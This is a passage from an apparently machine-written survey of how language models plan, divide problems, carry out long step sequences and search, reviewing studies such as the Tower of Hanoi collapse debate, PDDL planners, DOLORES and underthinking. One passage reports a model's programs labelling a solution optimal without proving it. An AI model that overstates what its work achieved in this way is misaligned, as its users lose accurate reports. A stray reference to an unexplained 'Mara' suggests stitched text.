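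The researchers compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, with 25 attempts at each puzzle size. On the smallest puzzles, the models without extended reasoning did as well or better. The reasoning models led on medium-sized puzzles, but on the largest ones accuracy collapsed to zero for both kinds of model. Near the point of collapse, the reasoning models also wrote shorter reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Even when given the solution algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi, the models failed at about the same size.

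In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply largely written by Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) blamed the experiment's design. Each move takes about ten tokens, so a 64,000-token limit leaves room for only 12 or 13 disks, and some models wrote that they were stopping to avoid making the answer too long. River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a three-person boat, but the researchers counted every answer to it as a failure. Lawsen also asked several models for a program that would print the moves for 15 disks. The models did this with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, but Lawsen ran only a few trials.

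Shojaee and colleagues accepted some of this. Their revised paper, which appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, leaves out towers of more than 12 disks and River Crossing with six or more pairs. The collapse remains, because it begins at seven or eight disks. With eight disks, which require 255 moves, the first illegal move typically came around move 40. Models mostly failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. Lawsen concedes that the collapse comes well before the token limit and suggests that models misjudge how much they can write. This could explain why a list of moves stops early, but not why it contains an illegal move near the beginning.

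The program test is also inconclusive, because the Tower of Hanoi is a well-known programming exercise and the models may have remembered the solution. The puzzle is also a poor test of planning. Once a solver knows the rule, every move follows from it, and the only difficulty left is making hundreds of moves without a mistake. The models failed even when given the algorithm, which suggests that their difficulty was in carrying out the plan. River Crossing is better evidence of weak planning, since its solution is short and the solver has real choices to make, though Shojaee and colleagues suspect that models had simply seen few examples of the larger versions.

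Later models did better. GPT-5 produced a valid 1,729-step plan for one of Corrêa and colleagues' lift tasks. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5-mini solved 73 per cent of the Tower of Hanoi puzzles without help.

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, April 2026) extended Apple's design to nine puzzles and six models. GPT-5 Pro passed about 80 per cent of the tests and Gemini 3 Pro more than 70 per cent. Average success fell most steeply between the third and fourth levels of difficulty, but the level at which a model failed depended heavily on the puzzle. GPT-5 Pro solved logic puzzles up to the sixth level, while most of the other models started to fail at the third. In the Tower of Hanoi, GPT-5 Pro did not get past the third level, although Gemini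 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 did.

Utsho and colleagues conclude that models break down abruptly and so must rely on brittle shortcuts. Their evidence is weak. They define the collapse threshold as the point where accuracy falls fastest, and any declining curve has such a point. They designed the fifth level to exceed what models can usually do. They also counted incomplete answers as collapses and did not raise the token budget for harder puzzles, which leaves their result open to Lawsen's objection. Even a solver that follows the right procedure will fail suddenly if it has a small chance of error at each move and every extra disk doubles the number of moves.

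### Leaving the search to a planner

A model can also describe the task and let a classical planner find the plan. In La Malfa and colleagues' system, a language model called the orchestrator translates a written description into PDDL. A planner searches for a solution, and a validator reports any errors. The orchestrator then chooses an agent to repair the description, such as one that corrects syntax or one that looks for missing constraints, and the planner tries again. The system allows up to four rounds.

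The researchers compared this system with the same models planning directly, on four sets of tasks from PlanBench and three from Google's Natural Plan benchmark, which covers everyday scheduling. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

| Task | GPT-5.4 alone | GPT-5.4 with system | Gemini 3 Flash alone | Gemini 3 Flash with system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depots | 21.3 | 90.0 | 99.2 | 99.0 |
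| Logistics | 49.3 | 100.0 | 96.8 | 97.5 |
| Blocksworld, renamed | 33.3 | 100.0 | 97.0 | 97.3 |
| Logistics, renamed | 7.3 | 100.0 | 97.5 | 97.3 |
| Scheduling a meeting from calendars | 82.9 | 85.3 | 93.0 | 93.0 |
| Meeting friends across a city | 85.3 | 81.3 | 84.4 | 84.0 |
| Planning a trip | 5.3 | 3.3 | 98.4 | 98.0 |

On PlanBench, the system greatly improved GPT-5.4's results but barely changed Gemini 3 Flash's. GPT-5.4 could evidently represent the tasks well enough for a planner to solve them, even where its own plans failed, so its weakness was in finding or writing out the plan rather than in understanding the rules.

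GPT-5.4's direct scores are suspiciously low. They average 28 per cent on the four PlanBench sets, while the smaller and older GPT-5-mini averaged 77 per cent. One possible explanation is that GPT-5.4 ran with little or no extended reasoning. GPT-5-mini also graded the plans by judging whether each matched a reference answer, which is less reliable than using a validator. When it graded the same answers three times, scores for a set of tasks varied by as much as 12 points. That is too little to explain the large gaps on PlanBench, but it makes the small differences in scheduling meaningless. The trip-planning scores have another problem, because the reference answers count a travel day as time in both cities, while the GPT-5 models the researchers inspected counted it only in the departure city.

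Using a planner can also make results worse. On hard Sokoban tasks, the system raised GPT-5-mini's success rate from about 13 to 34 per cent but cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 78 to 20 per cent. A planner can only solve the task that the model describes, so a mistake in the description can cause the system to fail on a problem that the model could have solved directly.

The orchestrator's choice of what to repair next is a form of process control, and a small model can learn it. In *Training the Orchestrator*, Mangannavar, Dugar and colleagues (2026) collected records of repairs by a larger model, kept those that ended in a plan the validator accepted, and trained a small model to make the same choices. They left three obvious decisions to fixed rules. The small model did at least as well as GPT-5-mini in the same role and came within three percentage points of Gemini 3 Flash. Its orchestration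 cost $0.004 a task, compared with $0.18 for GPT-5-mini. In *Planning in the LLM Era*, Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2026) favour using language models to write planners, which can then run with little further help from a model.

### Valid plans and methodical planning

Corrêa and colleagues' results show that a model can produce valid plans, but not that it plans methodically. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and built the goal from scratch, as in the four-move plan for A, B, C and D. This strategy wastes more moves as the stack gets taller. Moving the top block of a 100-block tower onto a separate block would take 198 moves instead of one.

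Taking everything apart is still a reasonable method when any valid plan will do. It always works, needs no search, and never moves a block more than twice. Finding the shortest plan is much harder. Lawsen points out that it is NP-hard in Blocksworld, so no known method is fast on every large task. Corrêa and colleagues accepted plans of any length and did not ask for short ones, so shorter plans would not have improved Gemini's results. A better test of its method would penalize each move and check whether Gemini starts to leave well-placed blocks alone.

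Language models can't guarantee that a plan is valid or as short as possible, and a model's failure to find a plan doesn't show that none exists. Classical planners can guarantee that the plans they return are valid, and some can also guarantee the shortest plan, though many don't. Corrêa and colleagues judge that classical planners still have a decisive advantage when the plan must be as short as possible.

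Disorder was easier to see in the 8-puzzle, in which the solver slides numbered tiles around a small grid. Schepanowski and Ling (2025), in *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, tested four models on this puzzle without tools and told them about their mistakes. This feedback helped some models, but many of their successful runs were long and indirect.

An agent that acts step by step can also fail to plan ahead at all. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues gave 50 tasks to four models, first asking for a complete plan and then letting the models act one step at a time. The agents could inspect the current state at any time, but an impossible action ended the attempt. The best model, GPT-4o, solved 77.5 per cent of the solvable tasks when it wrote a complete plan and 40 per cent when it acted as an agent.

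An agent could have avoided this drop by reading the whole task in four calls, writing the same plan it would have written if asked only for a plan, and then carrying it out within its call limit. Instead, the agents tended to commit to one action at a time. They checked the state before only 7.3 per cent of their actions, and about two-thirds of attempts at solvable tasks ended with an impossible action. The models that wrote complete plans did better without being able to check the state at all, so too little checking can't be the whole explanation. The researchers suspect that the agents committed to actions too early, relying on beliefs about the state that they rarely tested. Telling an agent to write a full plan before its first action would test this.

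The models also rarely identified tasks that no plan could solve. Ten of the 50 tasks were impossible, for example because the destination city had no lorry to make the final delivery. The models identified these as impossible in 32 of 360 attempts, or 8.9 per cent, and wrongly called a solvable task impossible only once in 1,440 attempts. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues deliberately chose models without reasoning training, from the GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 families, so these figures are weak evidence about current agents. In another study, an early reasoning model, o1-preview, did somewhat better, identifying 27 per cent of unsolvable Blocksworld tasks. Corrêa and colleagues reported much stronger planning results, but they scored models only on finding plans, so their study doesn't show whether newer models are better at identifying impossible tasks.

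## Dividing a problem into parts and completing them

Unlike planning tasks, most problems do not come with a list of the actions a solver can take, so the solver must first decide how to divide the work into parts.

One test question about a made-up encyclopaedia of invented people asks for the friend of the daughter-in-law of the person born on 3 May 984. That person is Earle Coe, whose article mentions a son, Reggie, but no daughter-in-law. Reggie's article names his wife, Lissa, and Lissa's article names her friend, Bobbie Luu.

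Reaching the answer, Bobbie Luu, takes four skills, and a solver can fail at any of them. It may guess a name after a single search because it doesn't see that the question needs dividing. It may choose the wrong parts, by looking for an entry marked "daughter-in-law" instead of finding the son and then the son's wife. It may get a part wrong, for example by mistaking Earle's own wife for Reggie's. Or it may identify everyone correctly but combine the results badly and answer "Lissa". *Deep Reasoning in General Purpose Agents via Structured Meta-Cognition* (2026) describes an agent that failed at choosing the parts. It read Earle's article, saw no daughter-in-law and gave a blank answer.

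### Early studies

In 2022, Press and colleagues tested GPT-3 models on questions that join two facts. The models could often give each fact separately but still got the joined question wrong, which Press and colleagues called the compositionality gap. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) measured the gap in newer models by counting how many joined questions a model got wrong when it could answer both parts separately. In one task, the model is given a book title and must answer with the author's year of birth. For *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas*, this means recalling John Boyne and then his birth year, 1971.

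The gap was 72 per cent for the smallest Llama 3 model and 39 per cent for the largest. It was 49 per cent for GPT-4o, which had to answer immediately, but 18 per cent for the reasoning model o4-mini, which could work through the steps first.

A model that must answer immediately can't write down the author's name, so the gap partly measures how much work the model can do internally. Greenblatt, in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, asked models questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died, and allowed no written working. GPT-4 got 9.7 per cent of such two-step questions right. Gemini 3 Pro got 46 per cent right, and 60 per cent when the numbers from 1 to 300 followed the question. Those numbers say nothing about the answer, but they give the network more computation before it has to reply. (Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that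 turns its reasoning off, so there is a small chance that it sometimes reasoned out of sight.)

A model can also answer a two-step question correctly without dividing it in a way researchers can detect. Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for the intermediate fact in the internal activity of a small Llama model. When the model was asked for the Spanish translation of a word's opposite, the English opposite appeared before the answer. But the director's name did not appear when the model was asked for the birth year of a film's director, even when it answered correctly.

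*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) tested language models on longer chains of steps in multiplication, logic puzzles and a problem about choosing numbers from a list. GPT-4 correctly multiplied only 59 per cent of pairs of three-digit numbers. After the researchers trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications, it was almost perfect on the sizes in its training data but failed on larger ones, even when the training examples included every intermediate step. The researchers concluded that the models were matching familiar fragments of calculations instead of learning the procedure, and that such models might be inherently limited on complex tasks of this kind.

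Least-to-most prompting, an early method from 2022, has the model first break a question into smaller ones, then solve those and use the results to answer the original, as *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains. In later versions, the model chooses each smaller question only after seeing the previous answer, or divides one again if it is still too hard.

### Testing the division itself

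A wrong final answer doesn't show whether the division was bad or the solver failed at one of the parts. Some researchers therefore grade the division directly. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) reports a manual review of 120 divisions written by the open model Qwen2.5-72B, which judged most of them usable. *PCTD* (2026) used judge models to rate divisions for the size of the parts, completeness and logical consistency. Three leading models scored between 4.17 and 4.36 out of 5 overall, though this score also covered how well they reworded requests. The scores are too close to separate the models clearly, and a division can look sensible without leading to the right answer.

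Cheng, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *DecompGym*, set a harder test, in which models had to write programs that solve optimisation problems by a prescribed kind of division. In one problem, a mill cuts wide rolls into the narrower widths that customers have ordered, using as few rolls as possible. There are too many ways to cut a roll to list them all, so the program starts with a few cutting patterns. A master problem decides how many rolls to cut in each pattern, allowing fractions of a roll for now, and works out how much roll one more piece of each width would cost. A subproblem then looks for a new pattern that satisfies

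$$\sum_i v_i a_i > 1$$

where $v_i$ is the cost of one more piece of width $i$, measured in rolls, and $a_i$ is the number of such pieces in the pattern. The pieces in such a pattern are worth more than the one roll they use up, so the program adds the pattern and solves the master problem again. When no such pattern exists, the fractional solution can't get any better.

Twelve current models each attempted 81 problems. A program had to finish within 60 seconds and come within 1 per cent of the best possible result. GPT-6 Astra also read the code to check that it used the prescribed method. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol passed every problem on the first attempt. Claude Sonnet 5 scored lowest, at 56.8 per cent.

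GPT-6 Astra rejected the method in 108 attempts, including retries, and 93 of these had passed every check on the output. Nearly all the rejections had the same cause, and 92 of the rejected attempts came from Claude Sonnet 5. Its programs divided the problem correctly and found the best solution in whole rolls using the patterns they had already generated. They then labelled that solution optimal without proving that other patterns couldn't give a better one.

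Claude Sonnet 5 would have scored 81 per cent if Cheng and colleagues had ignored this fault, so its low score is weak evidence of how well it can choose parts. The fault was also easy to correct. When models received advice based on GPT-6 Astra's explanation of what was wrong with their method, the next attempt succeeded in 41 of 44 cases. But the instructions named the method, so the test doesn't show whether a model would divide the problem without being told to. GPT-6 Astra also judged its own programs, so its perfect score would be more convincing with a judge from another company.

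In *Select-Then-Decompose*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) separated the skills of dividing a problem and solving its parts by giving each task to a different model. They tried all nine pairings of three sizes of Qwen2.5 on competition mathematics. A larger solver improved accuracy much more than a larger divider did. This may be because dividing the problems was easier than solving the parts, or because a strong solver made up for poor divisions.

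*Solver-Aware Decompositions for Programming-by-Example* (2026) argues that a good way to divide a problem also depends on what the solver can do. Dividing tasks helped small open models little when they had no training in the task's programming language. Llama-3.1-8B solved 5 of 200 tasks directly and 15 when they were divided into parts.

### How errors build up

Even if a model divides a problem well, an error in one part can make the whole solution wrong. If each step succeeds independently with probability $p$ and a single error ruins the result, a chain of $H$ steps succeeds with probability $p^H$. A chain of 100 steps therefore succeeds about 37 per cent of the time when $p$ is 0.99 and about 90 per cent of the time when $p$ is 0.999.

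Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange this to find the longest task a solver can complete with probability $s$:

$$H \approx \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

A model with a step accuracy of 0.99 has an even chance of completing a task of about 69 steps, and raising the accuracy to 0.999 extends this to about 693 steps. This improvement of less than one percentage point would hardly show in a test of single steps, but it allows the model to complete tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success.

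The formula treats every mistake as fatal, whereas some mistakes fade and others grow. Cai and colleagues describe this with a recursion:

$$e_{t+1} = J_t\, e_t + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $e_t$ is the error in the solution at step $t$, $J_t$ is how strongly the next step passes that error on, and $\varepsilon_t$ is any new error. When the problem involves a single number, the old error shrinks if $J_t$ is between −1 and 1 and grows if it is outside that range.

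One way to find the square root of 9 is to make a guess, average it with 9 divided by the guess, and repeat. A guess of 4 gives 3.125, which gives about 3.0025. The method shrinks errors, so later steps correct a small slip. By contrast, someone who miscounts by one and then doubles the number ten times will be wrong by 1,024. In a running total, $J_t$ is exactly 1, so an early mistake stays the same size. If every step halves the old error and adds at most 1, the accumulated error cannot exceed 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, which is 2.

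When a solution involves many quantities, $J_t$ is a matrix, and whether an error grows depends on which quantities it affects and how later steps use them. Checking can reduce new errors, and going back to an earlier state can remove those that have built up. Cai and colleagues offer the recursion as an aid to analysis, since a written argument isn't a list of numbers and no one has measured $J_t$ for one. However, some agents behave as if errors grow. In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026), agents that chose each step by how good it looked at the time rarely recovered from an early mistake, while agents that looked ahead often did.

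### Carrying out a plan over many steps

Sinha and colleagues tested how well models carry out a long task when they are given the plan. They gave each model a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. When the models didn't write out their reasoning, all but the smallest were almost always right on the first turn. But by turn 15, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

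The models also became less accurate as they went on. To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with their own. When all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy still fell somewhat by turn 100, presumably because the text had become long. The more wrong answers the researchers put in, the further accuracy fell. Larger models were less affected by the length, but earlier wrong answers still made them less accurate. One mistake therefore makes the next more likely, so the chance of success at each step is not constant.

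Qwen3 models with extended reasoning did not have this problem, even when all their earlier answers were wrong. Removing the earlier turns helped models without extended reasoning, but telling them to check their answers did not fully solve the problem.

The researchers also measured how many words a model could add up in one go with at least 80 per cent accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432, and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. If the steps were independent, accuracy on each step would be about 99.99 per cent for GPT-5 and 99.8 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The inherent limit that Dziri and colleagues suspected seems less likely given GPT-5's result, although addition is easier than multiplication and a model can add the numbers in any order.

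*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) gave models the solution strategies for the Tower of Hanoi and Checkers Jumping and tested how well they carried them out. Asking for one move at a time and showing the model only the current position generally worked better than asking for all the moves at once. This is consistent with Sinha and colleagues' finding, because each request starts without a record of earlier mistakes.

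However, a model that sees only the current position can't tell that an earlier move was wrong. One safeguard is to ask for each move repeatedly until one answer is three votes ahead. If the model is choosing between the right move and one wrong move, and picks the right one with probability $p$, the right move wins the vote with probability

$$\frac{p^3}{p^3 + (1-p)^3}$$

The vote is correct 99.9 per cent of the time when $p$ is 0.9, but only 7 per cent of the time when $p$ is 0.3.

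In the Tower of Hanoi, the models were usually right in every position, so voting worked well. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a system that sustained a million-step task by dividing it, detecting errors locally and voting. In Checkers Jumping, each model was usually wrong in a few positions, and a single hard step mattered more than the length of the task. With voting, GPT-5.2 solved 96 per cent of puzzles with 16 pieces on each side, which take 288 moves, but none with 15, which take only 255.

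Pushkin and Abbé's method handles such steps by looking ahead. When the votes on a move disagree, the model works out eight moves in a row, starting from the current position and from the one before it, and the researchers' program takes a vote among these longer attempts. A wrong move can lead to a contradiction a few moves later, which gives the model a chance to notice the mistake. GPT-5.2 solved every 15-piece puzzle with this method, so using the smallest possible steps was not the best way to divide this task.

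### Proofs with the right idea and a wrong step

Writing a proof, unlike solving the Tower of Hanoi, requires finding the idea as well as carrying it out. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, tested 24 models on 15 tasks, such as writing proofs, checking them and filling gaps. The proofs use a very simple formal notation, so a program can check every line. The program ignores minor slips in notation and reports the first real error in the reasoning, which helps to distinguish a bad strategy from a good one carried out badly.

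Frontier models often had a surprisingly good strategy but made mistakes carrying it out. On proofs in basic propositional logic, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94 per cent and GPT-4.1 scored 35 per cent. On a harder set, o3 scored 22 per cent and o4-mini 6 per cent, and no model solved the most difficult tasks. Better models had appeared by the end of 2026, so these scores are more useful for understanding how models fail than for judging what they can do now.

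Models also often wrote a false step that they rejected when the researchers showed it to them in isolation. This is good evidence of a gap in method, because the models could recognise the mistake but did not do so while writing the proof. The evidence would be weaker for a model that also rejected many correct steps, since it would reject some of its own mistakes by chance.

### Dividing a task recursively

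One way to avoid such mistakes is to keep every part small enough for a model to get right. DOLORES, the agent in *Deep Reasoning in General Purpose Agents via Structured Meta-Cognition*, does this by following a recursive rule:

$$\text{solve}(x) = \text{run}(\text{divide}(x))$$

A language model divides a task by writing a short program, guided by worked examples of dividing similar tasks. The program can do ordinary calculations, send a single query to a language model, or call "solve" on a smaller task. Each call to "solve" starts a new copy of the agent with its own context. The agent writes and runs the program one piece at a time, so it can change the division based on earlier results. A branch ends when its program makes no further calls to "solve". On average, the deepest branch went about three levels down.

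In one task, the agent DOLORES had to find what percentage of the dice rolls in a long transcript of role-playing games were fours. A rival agent searched the whole text for the digit 4 and answered 8 per cent. DOLORES split the transcript into eight episodes and gave each to a separate copy of itself, which counted the rolls and the fours. It then added the counts and got 26 fours in 1,188 rolls, or 2 per cent. Adding counts was better than averaging eight percentages, which would give the wrong answer if some episodes had more rolls than others.

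The researchers compared DOLORES with four other agents. ReAct alternates between reasoning and using tools, and CodeAct does the same by writing code. An open-source Deep Research agent has a manager that sends out search agents, and RLM uses code to split up long texts. DOLORES scored highest in 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, and on average scored 24.8 per cent higher than the best rival. It also used 12.9 times as many tokens, so the researchers brought the best rival up to about the same number by running it several times on each question and taking a majority vote. The table shows the results for Qwen3-32B, with scores out of 100.

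| Benchmark | Best rival, single run | Best rival, voting | DOLORES | DOLORES without examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynthWorlds (linking facts across invented documents) | 31.3 | 33.7 | 34.6 | 4.1 |
| PhantomWiki (the encyclopaedia of invented people) | 26.6 | 24.7 | 36.9 | 11.3 |
| DeepSearchQA (research on the web) | 15.5 | 15.9 | 24.1 | 13.9 |
| Oolong-real (counting and tracking in long transcripts) | 7.2 | 7.2 | 13.2 | 3.6 |

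Two of these leads are doubtful, because the lead over voting on SynthWorlds is smaller than the margin of error and the rival on DeepSearchQA had scored 23.0 in an earlier run. On Oolong-real, DOLORES had examples written for that kind of task, while its rivals had only their standard ones. PhantomWiki gives the best evidence that the division itself helped, because the rivals there mostly had examples made for the benchmark and voting did not help them.

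The researchers wrote between 5 and 10 examples for each benchmark, based on how they would solve similar tasks themselves. Without these examples, scores fell by about 70 per cent on average. Scores were even lower when the model was given general principles for dividing tasks instead. Much of the skill in choosing the parts therefore came from people. However, the experiment covered only older open models. The best models in Cheng and colleagues' test designed their own parts without any examples, although they knew which method to use.

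### When dividing makes things worse

Dividing a problem can do harm when the parts affect one another. Someone who looks separately for the cheapest flight and the cheapest hotel may find that they are for different nights. A better division keeps decisions that depend on each other in the same part. *An approach for systematic decomposition of complex llm tasks* (2025) does this for logic puzzles by finding which conditions belong to the same subproblem and showing them to the model together. This raised Claude's success rate from 49.3 to 58.1 per cent. Parts can also exchange information, as in the mill problem, where costs and cutting patterns pass between the master problem and the subproblem.

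Information can also get lost between the parts. In *Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning* (2025), a model that divides a subproblem further sees only the subproblem's description, not the original problem. This keeps the text short, but each description must include everything the model will need. If Mara had asked a colleague to check the code that adds up sales without telling him that the only wrong total was for the day the clocks went back, he would have been unlikely to find the fault.

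A capable model may also do better by solving the whole problem directly. Using GPT-4o-mini, Liu and colleagues compared ordinary written working with a method that made a plan and carried out its parts in separate calls. On school arithmetic, ordinary working scored 93.5 per cent and the divided method 90.8 per cent. On a writing task built around five trivia questions, it scored 49.6 per cent and the divided method 64.3 per cent. The trivia questions don't depend on one another, while the steps of an arithmetic problem usually do. The divided method also used about four times as many tokens.

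DOLORES's only loss was with Llama-3.3-70B, the largest of its three models, where it scored 35.9 on SynthWorlds to CodeAct's 48.0. Liu and colleagues' system doesn't always divide a problem. It chooses an approach to suit the task, estimates confidence in the answer, and moves to a more elaborate division only when confidence is low.

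## Searching among possible solutions

In the 24 game, the solver must turn four numbers into 24 by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing, using each number once. With 12, 13, 2 and 8 there are 36 possible first steps, such as 13 − 12 = 1. That step leaves 1, 2 and 8, so there are 18 possible second steps, and then 6 possible third steps with the last two numbers. This gives 36 × 18 × 6 = 3,888 complete attempts, some of them equivalent.

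A systematic solver can work through these without missing or repeating any. Suppose it has reached 1, 2 and 8 and tries 1 × 2 = 2. It now has 2 and 8, which can't make 24. The solver notes that 1 × 2 has failed and goes back to 1, 2 and 8, the last point where it had something left to try. Then it tries 1 + 2 = 3, and 3 × 8 = 24. Computer scientists call this depth-first search. The solver has to keep track of what has failed, go back to exactly the right numbers, and stop for a reason, such as finding an answer or running out of possibilities.

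### Systematic and wandering search

Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers*, argue that reasoning models wander among possible solutions instead of searching like this. They call a search systematic if the series of states it visits meets three conditions:

- validity: every move follows the rules of the problem;
- effectiveness: the search reaches at least one solution;
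- necessity: every visit helps to reach a solution or rule out an alternative, so that cutting it out would break the sequence or lose a solution or a dead end.

The researchers chose eight tasks with a standard procedure: counting items, finding the maximum in a moving window, counting islands on a grid, measuring how many edits separate two strings, grouping points into clusters, finding prime factors, listing the distinct orderings of a list, and the 24 game. They told the models to write each step in a fixed format, so that a program could compare the working with a correct trace. The failures fell into three classes:

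| Class | Failures |
|---|---|
| Invalid exploration | Breaking the limits of the problem, skipping part of the search, going back to the wrong state |
| Unnecessary exploration | Revisiting a state, repeating the same steps in a loop |
| Evaluation error | Using out-of-date information, miscalculating, giving a conclusion that doesn't match the working |

In one 24 game with 12, 13, 2 and 8, a model went back and forth between the same two attempts 90 times, until it used up its token budget. This failure is real whether or not the trace is faithful, because writing out the repetitions used up the budget.

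Lu and colleagues measured how performance changed with problem size on only one task, listing orderings. All six models, including o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, found a smaller share of the orderings as their number grew, and the smaller models declined sooner. Token limits may explain some of that decline, since a long list takes many tokens and three of the models were limited to 32,768. For the other tasks, the paper gives examples of failures but no failure rates.

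The necessity condition rules out some good searches. A player who tries 12 × 13 = 156 may sensibly drop it as far too big without checking all 108 ways to continue. The visit then counts as unnecessary, because the player has reached neither a solution nor a dead end. Under the effectiveness condition, a solver that tries everything and correctly concludes that there is no solution can never count as systematic. Yet a lucky guess that goes straight to the answer meets all three conditions. The definition is therefore more useful as a list of faults to look for than as a test of whether a solver searches well.

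Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models*, measure focus on a scale instead. They turn a model's working on a grid puzzle into a graph, where each claim, such as "the cell at row 3 and column 4 is 9", links to the claims that follow from it. They then imagine a quantity flowing from the starting claims along these links and calculate

$$\eta = \frac{\log |V| - H}{\log |V| - \log |C^*|}$$

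where $|V|$ is the number of claims, $|C^*|$ is the number needed to state the solution, and $H$ is the entropy of the flow, which is higher when the flow spreads more evenly. If it spreads evenly over every claim, $\eta$ is 0. If it spreads evenly over only as many claims as the solution needs, $\eta$ is 1.

Two correct solutions by Qwen3 235B to the same puzzle had very different graphs, one focused and one diffuse. Traces with a higher $\eta$ tended to contain more accurate claims and to go wrong later, but $\eta$ had no significant link with length, so a long trace isn't necessarily unfocused. However, $\eta$ penalises claims that the solution doesn't use, including some sensible attempts to rule things out.

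### How missed branches add up

Lu and colleagues use a simple model to show why wandering matters more on harder problems. The solver searches a tree that splits in two at every level, and sometimes overlooks a branch. If $q$ is the chance of keeping the branch it needs, $d$ is the depth of the tree and $m$ is the number of solutions, the chance of finding at least one solution is

$$P = 1 - \left(1 - q^{\,d-1}\right)^m$$

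With $q$ = 0.95 and one solution, the solver succeeds about 81 per cent of the time at depth 5, 38 per cent at depth 20 and 8 per cent at depth 50. With ten solutions, it succeeds about 99 per cent of the time at depth 20 but only 57 per cent at depth 50. A benchmark of shallow problems with many solutions could therefore make a careless solver look almost perfect.

The figure for ten solutions assumes that the solver finds or misses each one independently. In a real tree, solutions often share branches, so having many of them may help the solver less. If all ten lie beyond the same 15 choices, the solver must get all 15 right to find any of them, and its chance of success can't be more than 0.95¹⁵, or about 46 per cent.

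The formula is also pessimistic in assuming that the overlooked branch is always the one the solver needs. Lu and colleagues describe a solver that overlooks one of the two branches with probability $1 - q$. If it overlooked either branch at random 5 per cent of the time, it would keep the needed one 97.5 per cent of the time and succeed at depth 20 with a single solution about 62 per cent of the time. A solver with good judgement could do even better by dropping many branches but rarely the right one.

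GPT-5's results on Berdoz and colleagues' 21 puzzles fell similarly. The model solved 83.8 per cent at the easiest level, 69.5 and 58.1 per cent at the next two, and 5.7 per cent at the hardest. Missed branches are one possible reason, but a harder puzzle also gives a model more chances to make an ordinary mistake.

### Changing approach too soon

A solver can also fail by abandoning a good approach. In *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) called this underthinking and looked for it in early reasoning models. One model split each response wherever a phrase such as "alternatively" marked a real change of approach. Two other models, given the correct answer, judged whether each approach could have led to it. On problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, wrong responses were on average more than three times as long as right ones and changed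 approach about five times as often.

The researchers scored underthinking by how much of each wrong response came after the first promising approach:

$$U = \frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{L_1 - F_1}{L_1} + \dots + \frac{L_n - F_n}{L_n}\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of wrong responses, $L_1$ is the length of the first one in tokens, $F_1$ is its length up to the end of its first promising approach, and so on for the others. One response had a promising approach in its first 411 tokens but ran to 7,681, so it scored about 0.95. A response with no promising approach scores 0, since the model had no approach worth continuing.

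More than 70 per cent of wrong responses contained at least one approach that the judges accepted. This is weak evidence of underthinking, because the judges were right only about 82 per cent of the time in a check on 90 examples. If they had an independent 18 per cent chance of accepting each bad approach, a response with six bad approaches would have a 70 per cent chance of containing at least one they accepted. The link between switching and wrong answers is also weak evidence that switching causes them, because hard problems lead to both. *SmartSwitch* (2025) later found that underthinking is more frequent on harder problems and in wrong answers, which is weak evidence of cause for the same reason.

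Wang and colleagues' attempted remedy is a better test. They lowered the model's scores for words such as "alternatively" during the first 600 tokens of each approach, which cut the odds of the model writing such a word by a factor of about 20.

| Model and test | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Switching words before | Switching words after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview, AIME 2024 | 38.3 | 44.1 | 16.1 | 13.9 |
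| QwQ-32B-Preview, graduate-level science | 57.6 | 59.1 | 21.1 | 7.3 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, hardest MATH-500 problems | 83.1 | 83.7 | 12.6 | 5.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, AIME 2024 | 61.4 | 64.1 | 8.2 | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1, AIME 2024 | 73.8 | 74.8 | 13.8 | 5.7 |

Accuracy rose every time, so some of the switching probably did harm. But the largest gain came with the smallest reduction in switching words, and most of the other gains were small even though switching words fell by more than half. Too much switching was therefore probably a minor cause of these models' mistakes. Telling DeepSeek-R1 to finish every idea lowered its accuracy to 72.4 per cent.

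### Thinking for too long

Reasoning models also do unnecessary work on simple problems, a pattern known as overthinking. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which these models kept returning to trivial or self-evident steps.

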